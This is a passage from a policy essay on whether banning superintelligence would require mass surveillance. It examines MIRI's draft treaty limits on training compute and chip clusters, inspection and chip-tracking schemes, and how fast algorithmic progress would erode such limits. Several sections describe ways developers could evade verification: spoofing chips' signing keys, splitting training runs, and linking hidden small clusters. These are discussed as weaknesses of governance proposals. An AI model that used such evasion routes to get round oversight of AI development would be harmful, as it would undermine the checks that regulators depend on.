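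By Bostrom's standard, this would probably be a Type 1 danger, like his example of a pathogen that a team of five could make in a year. But advanced AI chips would still be scarce, unlike glass and batteries. Governments might therefore contain even a Type 1 danger by controlling hardware, but they would need many more inspections and would be more likely to miss someone.

### A training run on a home computer

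In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes describes a scenario common in AI discussions a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little compute builds an unimpressive system that improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or months. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated that human-level AI would need at most about 10¹⁴ operations a second, based on the number of signals passing between neurons in the brain. A single high-end gaming graphics card is almost that fast.

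To enforce a ban in this case, governments would have to watch everybody who owned a good computer. Knowing where the computers were would help them very little, because there would be hundreds of millions and nearly all would be running games or spreadsheets. Officials would need to know what people ran on them, and perhaps what they had read about AI. This case is the closest match to Bostrom's bomb made of glass and batteries, and his argument for something like the Panopticon would apply. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

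Byrnes's estimate does not show that this case is likely. It concerns human-level AI, and it gives a computing speed rather than the total number of operations that training requires. A gaming card of that kind would take about 380 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. One reader of MIRI's post thought that 10²⁰ operations, which the same card could perform in two weeks, might be enough for superintelligence. Another reader objected to Byrnes's comparison because chips and brains run neural circuits so differently. Byrnes acknowledged the opposing view that the first human-level systems will barely reach that level on the world's largest clusters.

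A skeptic could add that if a method that needed so little computation existed, somebody would have found it already, because it would make so much money. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since people carried heavy suitcases for decades before wheeled ones became common. The reader who suggested 10²⁰ operations thought that a ban at that level would be very impractical to enforce, and that planners should look for a strategy that didn't need one. If superintelligence could be built on a home computer, a ban might fail even with mass surveillance.

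### Disasters that nobody intends

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty warns that if "anyone, anywhere" builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. On this view the builder's motives make no difference, so the danger resembles Bostrom's Type 0, the class for honest mistakes. Bostrom described Type 0 as a limiting case of Type 1 with no ill-intentioned people.

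However, Type 0 covers only builders who would go ahead even if they all coordinated perfectly. Bostrom illustrated this limit by imagining that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. If the test had destroyed the world, Bostrom would have classed the accident as Type 2a because a race had pushed the scientists into testing.

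Some AI executives are in a similar position. They know about the danger and continue partly because others will. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, and report that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. Other developers sincerely believe that the risk is tiny and would carry on even if every competitor stopped. Type 0 describes them better. AI could therefore belong to both classes, and a treaty that ended the race would still have to restrain people who saw no need for it.

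Threats of punishment would work better on these builders than on Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Most AI engineers want to be rich, admired or useful, and nearly all would probably find other work if they expected to go to prison for building superintelligence. The law would have to punish attempts to build it, as the British bill would, because there might be no courts left after a catastrophe.

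But many more people would build superintelligence for ordinary reasons than to deliberately end the world. Imagine that a million people could build it at home. If one in a million wanted to commit mass murder, the police would have to stop one person. If one in a thousand was ambitious enough to ignore the law and confident that the system was safe, the police would have to stop a thousand. Deterrence that worked on 99.9 percent of people would therefore fail, though it would work very well if only a few dozen companies could build superintelligence.

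Governments are harder to deter than companies, because a leader who expects superintelligence to bring lasting military supremacy may not fear any penalty. Greater caution by one developer isn't enough either. Bostrom thought it could prevent a Type 0 disaster only if less careful developers did not go on to build the same technology.

### How the class could change

The Type 2a label may be temporary, which is the strongest reason not to rely on it. Bostrom expected that some dangerous inventions would at first need special equipment and expertise, and become easy enough for an average person only after several years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models how this could happen with AI. As training methods improve, the developer with the most compute gains a given ability first, then one with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By then,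 the largest developer has much more capable systems.

Growth in hardware has a similar effect. GPT-4 was a huge project when OpenAI trained it, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimated that a company with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs of that size at once. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

The change could also be sudden. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so if somebody stole a dangerous model, many more people could use it than could have built it. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains such a model, because controlling how people run AI would require more invasive measures. They also worry that models that can do AI research might find methods efficient enough to make limits on chips ineffective.

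Advocates can reply that the largest developers are likely to reach the danger first, so a ban on large training runs would address the earliest risk and gain time. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes when protective technology makes the damage practical to prevent. For superintelligence, that might mean a reliable way to keep it under control. If researchers found one before home computers became powerful enough to train a superintelligence, governments would never need to watch individuals for this purpose. If they didn't, governments would have to choose between much more intrusive enforcement and letting the ban fail. Scher and colleagues would try to delay that choice by restricting research that reduces the computing power needed for training, but authorities would then have to monitor researchers as well as chips.

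### What this means for the second premise

The objection's second premise is that a ban requires monitoring all large computers and all AI research. The part about large computers is broadly right as long as superintelligence needs tens of thousands of chips, but those computers belong to companies and governments. Bostrom's case for universal surveillance applies to AI only if AI becomes a Type 1 danger, and even then only if people can build it with equipment that is already everywhere. A critic who invokes the Panopticon against a ban therefore has to argue that home computers are enough to build superintelligence, or soon will be. People who have tried to estimate the compute needed disagree, so this is possible but unproven.

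If anyone could build a catastrophic superintelligence at home, governments would come under pressure to watch everyone, with or without a treaty. Rejecting the ban would avoid that surveillance only if superintelligence were much less dangerous than its opponents think, or if some defense made it safe for individuals to have.

Classifying superintelligence as a Type 2a danger gives critics a different and better argument. Bostrom's answer to a race among powerful states is an authority that can hold all of them, including the strongest, to an agreement. Such an authority might have more power over governments than any institution has today, even if it never read anyone's private messages.

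## What limits on chips and data centers would require

Most advocates of a ban want governments to limit hardware, which they consider far less intrusive than watching people. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that a worldwide cap on AI computation would not need "privacy-shattering surveillance", though he admits it sounds as if it would. He thinks checking the cap would require help from only a handful of large companies. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence.

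His argument relies on the difference between software and hardware. Anyone can copy a program for almost nothing and send it abroad in seconds, but an advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and very few factories can make one. Besides TSMC and ASML, Scher and colleagues point to the two or three companies that dominate production of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone processors by that memory and by their specialized circuits. China has begun to make its own AI chips, however, so these companies do not control the entire supply.

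Large groups of chips also use conspicuous amounts of electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. The power lines and substations that supply them are visible in satellite images. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, roughly what an electric car draws from a fast home charger. Enforcing a hardware limit would therefore be more intrusive if it had to detect small groups of chips.

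### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted their limits as a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need permission and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but would not have to report smaller ones. Further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect would be capped at 10²³ operations. Many of those models are free to download, so governments could not stop people from using them, but could try to stop people from making them much more capable.

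Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the main ceiling by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The drafters set the ceiling low to leave a margin for error and for better training methods.

To get permission for a monitored run, a developer would have to submit all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical staff could ask for copies of the partly trained model. These requirements go well beyond counting machines, but they would affect only people who train fairly large models.

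Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents at a registered, monitored site. Governments would update the register every 90 days with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. Anyone moving chips would have to give two weeks' notice, and nobody could throw away a broken chip without official confirmation of its destruction. Monitors would track each new chip from the factory to its installation at a registered site.

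### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only together with the limits on training. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for 16 of them. At half of peak speed, they would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

MIRI's own figures are half as large, about a week and two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which an H100 processes twice as fast. The treaty would count each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so the shorter times better show what a cheater could do.

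Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore break the reporting rule within a week or two, probably without anyone noticing. Breaking the ban itself with the same chips would take years, and by then better chips would have made the project obsolete, unless the treaty had also stopped chips from improving.

### Who would fall under the rules

The rules would cover AI developers and cloud companies, but also every supercomputer and any university or business with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Most owners of very large data centers could keep their chips in place and accept monitors. Owners of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move them to a larger monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

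Very few individuals own that much hardware. Matching the speed of 16 H100s would take about 160 high-end gaming cards. But the treaty also limits a group's total memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Read literally, it would require a gaming café with 41 computers, each with a 32-gigabyte graphics card, to register as an AI cluster. The drafters would presumably fix this with an exemption, because they wanted a threshold that hobbyists would not cross by accident.

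Most chips are in a few places. OpenAI's chips alone would make more than 100,000 groups of 16. Scher and colleagues used data on AI supercomputers to project that authorities could register most of the world's chips quickly but would take much longer to find most of the clusters.

People who only use chatbots would not need permission or appear on any register. But their conversations pass through the data centers that inspectors would monitor, so their privacy would depend on what the inspectors could see there.

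### Finding the chips

The treaty's appendix sets a target date for finding clusters of each size. The times below assume 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for finding them | Value of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
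| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a banned run within hours, before the first day ended. For smaller clusters, the target dates fall at or before about the time a cheat would need to finish such a run. These dates fit poorly with the treaty's main text, which gives governments 120 days to register every group of more than 16 chips. The drafters estimate that many governments would miss that deadline through no fault of their own.

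Satellites can see data centers, as advocates often point out, but someone could break this treaty in four months with 100 chips, a group too small to see from space. To find such groups, officials would go through manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build and cool data centers, inspect suspicious sites, and pay whistleblowers. They might also pose as buyers on the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. These methods are ordinary detective work, like what police do to find stolen goods or illegal weapons, but they would still bring investigators into many offices and laboratories where nobody had done anything wrong.

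### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors had found the chips, they would have to make sure that nobody was using them for a banned run. At first, they would have continuous access to the sites and use tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use, heat and network traffic. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. The United States already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, but data centers, unlike reactors, can hold private data such as medical records.

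Inspectors can learn a lot about how chips are being used without reading any code. During training, chips have to exchange huge amounts of data with one another, while a chatbot's answer is only a little text. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested connecting chips in groups of, say, 128 and allowing only slow connections between the groups. The chips could then serve chatbot users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would verify this by checking the cables.

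The same report describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data center's operator logs what its chips do and a verifier checks the log. The operator must show that any unexplained time is too short for a banned run. This would be very demanding under a low ceiling, especially for the largest sites, which are also the easiest to find. A site with 100,000 H100s could do a banned run in under three hours, so its operator would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the chips' time over a year. If the ceiling were 10²⁷ operations, the operator would have to account for only a little over two-thirds.

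Scher and colleagues hope that security features on the chips will eventually replace most of the inspectors. They expect it will take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable government. Owners would then have to add the features to old chips or wait for new chips that have them.

### Other designs

Aguirre's plan would affect far fewer people than MIRI's. He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and require developers to register runs above 10²⁵. Stricter checks would apply to fast-connected clusters capable of at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s at full speed. Smaller clusters matter much less under his cap, because even 1,000 H100s would take more than 30 years to reach it. A university with 200 chips would be subject to MIRI's checks but not to Aguirre's stricter ones.

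Aguirre would also limit how fast an AI system can run, to 10²⁰ operations a second. MIRI's treaty has no such limit and would let people run existing models as much as they liked. Under Aguirre's plan, the hardware in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The governor would monitor how much computation the chips had done but would have no direct access to data or models.

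The higher cap provides less protection. Aguirre concedes that a limit on compute probably wouldn't prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption unless the limit was quite low, and he relies on licensing and legal liability for such systems. He also admits that his plan would look much like nationalizing computation, which he prefers to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

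Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine measures drawn mostly from Scher and Thiergart into what they call a "Compute Pause Button". The plan would register chips at the factory, record every later owner, and make cloud companies check the identity and plans of anyone renting a large amount of compute. Each chip could have a license for a set number of operations, after which it would stop or slow down until the authorities issued a new one. Governments could then pause AI development by refusing to renew licenses, even for chips they had never inspected in person.

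Scher and Thiergart surveyed ways to check compliance but did not draft a treaty. They assumed the likely cheaters were rich governments, and they recommended tracking chips from the factory onward because secret data centers might be hard to find and many small ones could work together. One of their methods checks a chip's location by timing its replies to signals. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometers of the signal's sender.

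These measures differ greatly in how much they reveal. The table starts with the least revealing.

| Measure | Who proposes it | What officials learn about users |
|---|---|---|
| Factory registry | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Which companies bought chips, and how many |
| Register of clusters | Scher and colleagues | Where each owner keeps its chips |
| Location checks | Scher and Thiergart, Aguirre | The rough position of each chip at any time |
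| Metering and licenses | Aguirre, Al Ramiah and colleagues | How much each owner computes, and when |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Names, declared projects and amounts rented |
| Repeating a sample of jobs | Scher and Thiergart, Scher and colleagues | Code and data from the sample, unless technology hides them |
| Permanent inspectors | Scher and colleagues | All code and data for monitored training, and possibly much else on the site |

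The measures up to and including metering mainly affect the companies that own chips, while identity checks also affect their customers, some of whom are individuals. The order also depends on what inspectors are instructed to do. An inspector who only counted machines and checked cables would learn less about customers than an official who read the cloud company's files from another continent, but the inspector would be better placed to exceed those instructions.

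### Trade secrets and customers' data

AI companies guard their training methods closely, and MIRI's treaty would let inspectors from a rival country see them. Training data can also include medical records, bank details and classified documents. The treaty would require supervised access and a log of what inspectors looked at, and would forbid them to remove data or storage devices. Inspectors could still remember what they read, and a clever training method may fit in a few sentences, so the rule against removing data protects patients' records better than it protects trade secrets.

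The treaty would let inspectors use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, such as relying on automatic instruments at an intelligence agency's data center. Governments would probably insist on this, but they would also be most likely to hide a forbidden project at such a site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries might consider unequal treatment unfair.

Engineers may be able to reduce the conflict between secrecy and checking. In one design, a tamper-proof box holds each AI chip together with a small supervising processor. The supervisor counts the operations behind each intermediate result and passes the count along with that result. Adding up the counts gives the total for the finished model. The supervisor could then prove to an outsider that the total was under the limit without revealing anything else. Another option is to rerun a sample of the declared jobs in a data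 center that both sides trust not to leak, and check whether the results match.

Nobody can use these methods on a large scale yet. Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of the supervising processor could be ready for existing chips in under two years, but they called a data center that both rivals trust "a tall order". They also wrote that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute in the meantime. If governments signed a treaty soon, inspections would therefore be most intrusive in its first few years.

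### The dispute over backdoors

Security features on chips would reduce the need for inspectors, but they raise the fear that someone else could spy on the chips or switch them off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against ever adding them, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them.

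Reber also rejected the comparison with phones that owners can lock remotely after a theft, since owners choose to use that feature. Aguirre uses the same comparison to show that remote controls can be secure. Phones do show that the engineering can work, but Reber's objection also has merit, because a treaty's controls would restrain owners rather than serve them.

The objection is much stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks. A location check uses a timing signal to find roughly where a chip is, whereas a shutdown order from the wrong person could disable a hospital or an army. MIRI's treaty lists remote deactivation among its possible tools. Aguirre suggests that a command could require signatures from several governors. This would stop one government from abusing the system alone, though it wouldn't help if a hacker found a flaw in the chip.

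American lawmakers have been debating the milder feature, location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling to China and would not limit AI training. PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*, says exported chips would need built-in location checks within 180 days. Officials would then study further measures, including ways to verify what chips are computing, and could make them compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

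Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in November that a later draft would let companies confirm chips' locations through inspections, written assurances or signals from the chips. None of these methods would let anyone switch a chip off. In early December Congress was still considering the proposal and might attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The head of one advocacy group said there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

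Opponents of the Chip Security Act make a version of Reber's argument. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could expose the systems that depend on the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change. It also says the checks would not enable government surveillance. That seems right for a simple timing signal, but any addition to a chip's software can contain mistakes.

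The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America wrote that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked.

Congress has found it easier to agree on rewarding informants. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to pay people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Relying on whistleblowers requires no changes to chips, but a treaty that relied only on them would work poorly in countries where informing on the government is dangerous. If a government refused both foreign inspectors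 and security features on its chips, its rivals would have little to rely on except informants, sales records and spying.

### Whether verification would work

These measures might be unreliable even if governments accepted all of them. Someone who extracted the secret key that a chip uses to sign its messages could have another computer impersonate the chip and report a false location. Owners of existing chips could decline to install tracking software. A developer could also split a large training run into pieces, each under the limit for a single chip or site.

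Limits on cables have a similar weakness. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research by Google DeepMind in which widely separated chips trained a model about as well as usual while exchanging roughly a hundredth as much data. If this method keeps improving, many small groups of chips could do the work of a large data center. Twenty-four hidden groups of 16 H100s, each small enough not to require registration, could reach MIRI's ceiling in about a month. Linking them would be illegal, but inspectors might have no reason to visit any of the sites.

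The best reply is that no single detection method has to catch everyone. Anyone evading the limit would have to obtain chips without leaving suspicious sales records, hide them, and trust every engineer and technician to keep quiet. The limit is also low enough to leave room for error. Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computation as MIRI would allow, and the model did not threaten civilization, so one secret run slightly above the limit would probably be harmless with 2025 training methods. That margin will last only if restrictions on research can stop those methods from improving.

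A cheat would need 24,000 hidden groups, 384,000 chips in all, running for a month to evade Aguirre's cap in the same way. Inspectors would be far more likely to notice an operation of that size, and could leave small laboratories alone. But the cap would allow every model trained with up to 10²⁷ operations, and nobody knows whether they would all be safe.

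## Why monitoring might spread to ordinary computers

A hardware limit caps how many calculations a developer can do, but researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the compute needed to train a model of any given ability has been falling quickly. If governments leave the limit alone, the models that people can train below it become more capable. To prevent this, governments have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut brings smaller and more ordinary computers under inspection. This is the strongest technical form of the objection to a ban, because it holds even if no official wants more power.

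### How fast a fixed limit would erode

Scher and colleagues make this argument about their own treaty. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and they write that the clusters inspectors must find would shrink at the same rate. Their limit starts at 16 H100-equivalents. After t years the equivalent limit would be 16/3ᵗ H100s, which falls to one H100 after about 2.5 years and to a high-end gaming card, about a tenth as fast, after 4.6 years.

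The ceiling on training would become less effective in the same way. After ten years of threefold annual improvement, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which one gaming card could perform in two or three days.

Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before. Combined with better algorithms, this makes a given model almost four times cheaper to train each year. If both trends lasted five years, about $550 would buy the training power of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025. If a treaty stopped chips but not algorithms from improving, the same training power would cost about $2,000, which is still less than a top gaming card.

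The drafters concede that unless something interrupts the trend, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and monitoring data centers would no longer be enough. They add that monitoring home computers is "certainly not morally desirable".

The sixteenfold safety margin would be used up in 2.5 years, but that does not mean one chip would then be dangerous. Suppose superintelligence would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, a thousand times the treaty's ceiling. If better methods cut that requirement threefold each year, it would fall to the ceiling in a little over six years. After about eleven years, it would be low enough that a gaming card could meet it by running for two years.

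### What the estimates measure

These dates depend heavily on the rate, and estimates of it differ widely. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an early OpenAI study, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition model, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, or about 1.7 times less each year.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its 95 percent interval as 1.5 to 64. Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

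Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of sixfold. They placed 179 models and 38 standard tests on a single scale of capability. For models that share the same recipe, they assumed that capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The term b represents the quality of the methods and data. Three families of Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by about 0.297 a year among the leading models. Reaching the same C a year later therefore takes about six times less compute (e^(0.297/0.168)). The least reliable part of this estimate is k, which was calculated from only twelve models. Depending on the model family, the estimated yearly reduction in compute ranges from none to fiftyfold.

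The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's drafters. For each of several score levels on an index of ten tests, Scher identified the models that each set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20-fold for the next year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

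The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* gave rates from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the method is noisy. One critic suspected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. Scher removed those models and still got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests, but agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

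The best guess in Epoch AI's article, which gives its author's personal view, is a factor of 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The table shows how long the 16-chip limit would take to shrink under each central estimate.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | 16 H100s to one H100 | 16 H100s to one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |
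| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 8 months | 1.2 years |

Under most of these estimates, a treaty that limited only hardware would need major revision before some signatories had finished registering their chips and setting up inspections.

### Hanson's argument that regulation must keep growing

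In September 2026, Robin Hanson estimated on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions had fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range of 3 to 30. As the cost falls, more countries and companies can afford AI of a given power. Hanson concluded that a regulator that wants to keep controlling AI of that power has to cover more of them every year, "without obvious limit". The regulator might begin with specialized chips and data centers, but other kinds of hardware would soon be able to do the same work.

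He expected similar trouble with software. Rules based on how today's models are built would miss AI built differently, and he saw no natural line between AI and other software. A definition broad enough to catch every powerful system could also cover most programs.

Hanson also considered regulating only the most powerful systems at any time and lifting the rules on older ones as better ones appeared. This might work if stronger AIs could restrain weaker ones. But if regulation held the strongest systems back, as a ban on superintelligence is meant to do, more and more developers would catch up and fall under the rules.

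His figure describes the cost of using AI more than the cost of building it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test performance fell at a similar rate, 5- to 10-fold a year, because of cheaper hardware and economic forces as well as better algorithms. It estimated that algorithms alone accounted for about a threefold fall each year. MIRI's treaty would let people run existing models freely, so a lower price for using them would not by itself widen the treaty's scope. Hanson's conclusion still follows at threefold a year, but the change he predicts would take longer.

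### Released models, longer thinking and scattered training

Three other developments could weaken a hardware limit even if training methods stood still.

Governments cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag may be longer in practice. *How far behind are open models?* put it at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, though small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. Capable models would therefore already be on private computers when a ban began, and older models can help train newer ones cheaply.

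Models can also gain ability after training by computing for longer before they answer. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models, which work this way, did as well on some tests as ordinary models trained with ten times the compute. A gain of that size equals about two years of progress at a threefold gain per year. Scher and colleagues see it as an early sign that training compute may become a less reliable guide to ability. If it does, inspectors would have to check how people use their models, and far more people use models than train them.

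The third development is better methods for training a model across distant sites, which would lead inspectors to monitor smaller sites and the traffic between them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives research on such decentralized training as an example of what a treaty might prohibit for this reason.

### Whether a research ban would slow the erosion

The table assumes that research continues at its present pace. MIRI's treaty would forbid most of the research that drives the trend, and Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the limit would last about 25 years instead of 2.5. At Scher's 20-fold rate, it would last a little over nine years instead of eleven months.

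Progress would probably slow by less than that, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work. Cutting the first 90 percent of research would therefore prevent less than 90 percent of the discoveries. Some single discoveries also bring large gains. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold on its own. Small experiments are often enough to start with. Research they cite found that about half the innovations behind two recent models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Inspectors would probably miss some groups using so few chips.

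Secrecy might help, since a discovery that stays inside one laboratory does not make anyone else's computer more dangerous. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how small developers catch up with large ones, concludes that secrecy only delays them unless shared progress stops completely. By the same reasoning, a research ban that people sometimes break would also only delay them.

A research ban is still the advocates' best reply, because even a ban that some researchers evaded could delay superintelligence by many years. But in proposing one, advocates accept part of the objection, since authorities would have to monitor research as well as hardware.

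### Catching up with old models and building new ones

The fastest estimates measure how little compute a developer needs to match an existing model, but a builder of superintelligence would have to make something new. Developers who are catching up know the goal is achievable, and they can train their own models on the leading model's output. In one early example that Epoch AI describes, a small model kept 97 percent of a larger one's performance with 3 percent of the larger one's training compute. If a ban stopped anyone from building the larger model, nobody could copy it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also warns that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they produce new ones.

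Evidence also suggests that small computers have benefited less than the averages imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested had reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than ten. When they added other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested, the total reduction from 2012 to 2023 was still less than a hundredfold, compared with the 22,000-fold that earlier work had found. They traced most of the difference to two changes that help more as training gets larger, chiefly the switch to transformers. They calculated that algorithms for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations might have improved only 20-fold in ten years. At that rate the 16-chip limit would take about nine years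 to shrink to one chip.

That result is less reassuring at the scale a treaty would regulate. Sixteen H100s can perform 10¹⁶ operations in about a second. For training of about 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 2.1-fold a year, which would shrink the limit from sixteen chips to one in 3.7 years. They extrapolated this estimate, because their largest experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ operations.

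If large gains do require large computers, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and Gundlach and colleagues say regulation might have that effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains the same data differently, suggesting that researchers may have developed methods suited to large computers because their computers kept getting larger. Under a ban, anyone who continued the work would have good reason to look for methods suited to small computers.

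### How long a ban would have to last

A temporary ban only has to last until people solve the problem it was meant to give them time for. If compute needs fall threefold a year, they fall 243-fold in five years, so a limit that began with a thousandfold margin would still have about fourfold left. If they fall tenfold a year, the margin would be gone after three years.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI say a halt might last decades, and that five years could reduce the risk substantially without being enough. Hanson thinks the word "pause" is misleading, because he sees little sign of a breakthrough in controlling AI and expects regulation to last as long as regulators stay worried. He also says people mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them, which a ban would prevent. A reader of his post replied that nearly half the danger of an unregulated race comes from careless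 mistakes, which developers could avoid by taking more time over safety methods they already know. If the reader is right, even a few years would be valuable, but the case for a ban that lasts decades depends much more on stopping research than the case for a short one.

### Evidence that could decide the dispute

Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 on the index he used after training with about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. That is a twentieth of the estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025 that scored almost 66. His critic predicted it would take 3 × 10²³. A result near either number would confirm that catch-up is much faster than threefold, provided that the index still measures the same abilities and the newer models were not just better prepared for its tests.

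Catch-up rates alone are not enough to predict what would happen under a ban, when the leading models stop improving. It would help to run larger versions of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, especially at 10²² operations and above, and to try improving small models without help from larger ones. Slow progress in both would favor the advocates, while rapid progress would mean that a hardware limit could remain effective for only a few years.

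Once a ban was in force, officials could test the best legally trained models each year. If models trained with the same compute kept improving, the research ban would not be fully working. The tests would show how quickly the safety margin was shrinking but not how much was left, since nobody can measure how much compute superintelligence takes without building it.

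## Monitoring AI research and researchers

MIRI wants to restrict research as well as hardware, because better algorithms and data would otherwise make any limit on chips less effective. Scher and colleagues also worry that somebody will find an approach to AI that is quite different from today's and needs so much less compute that limits on chips would do little to stop it.

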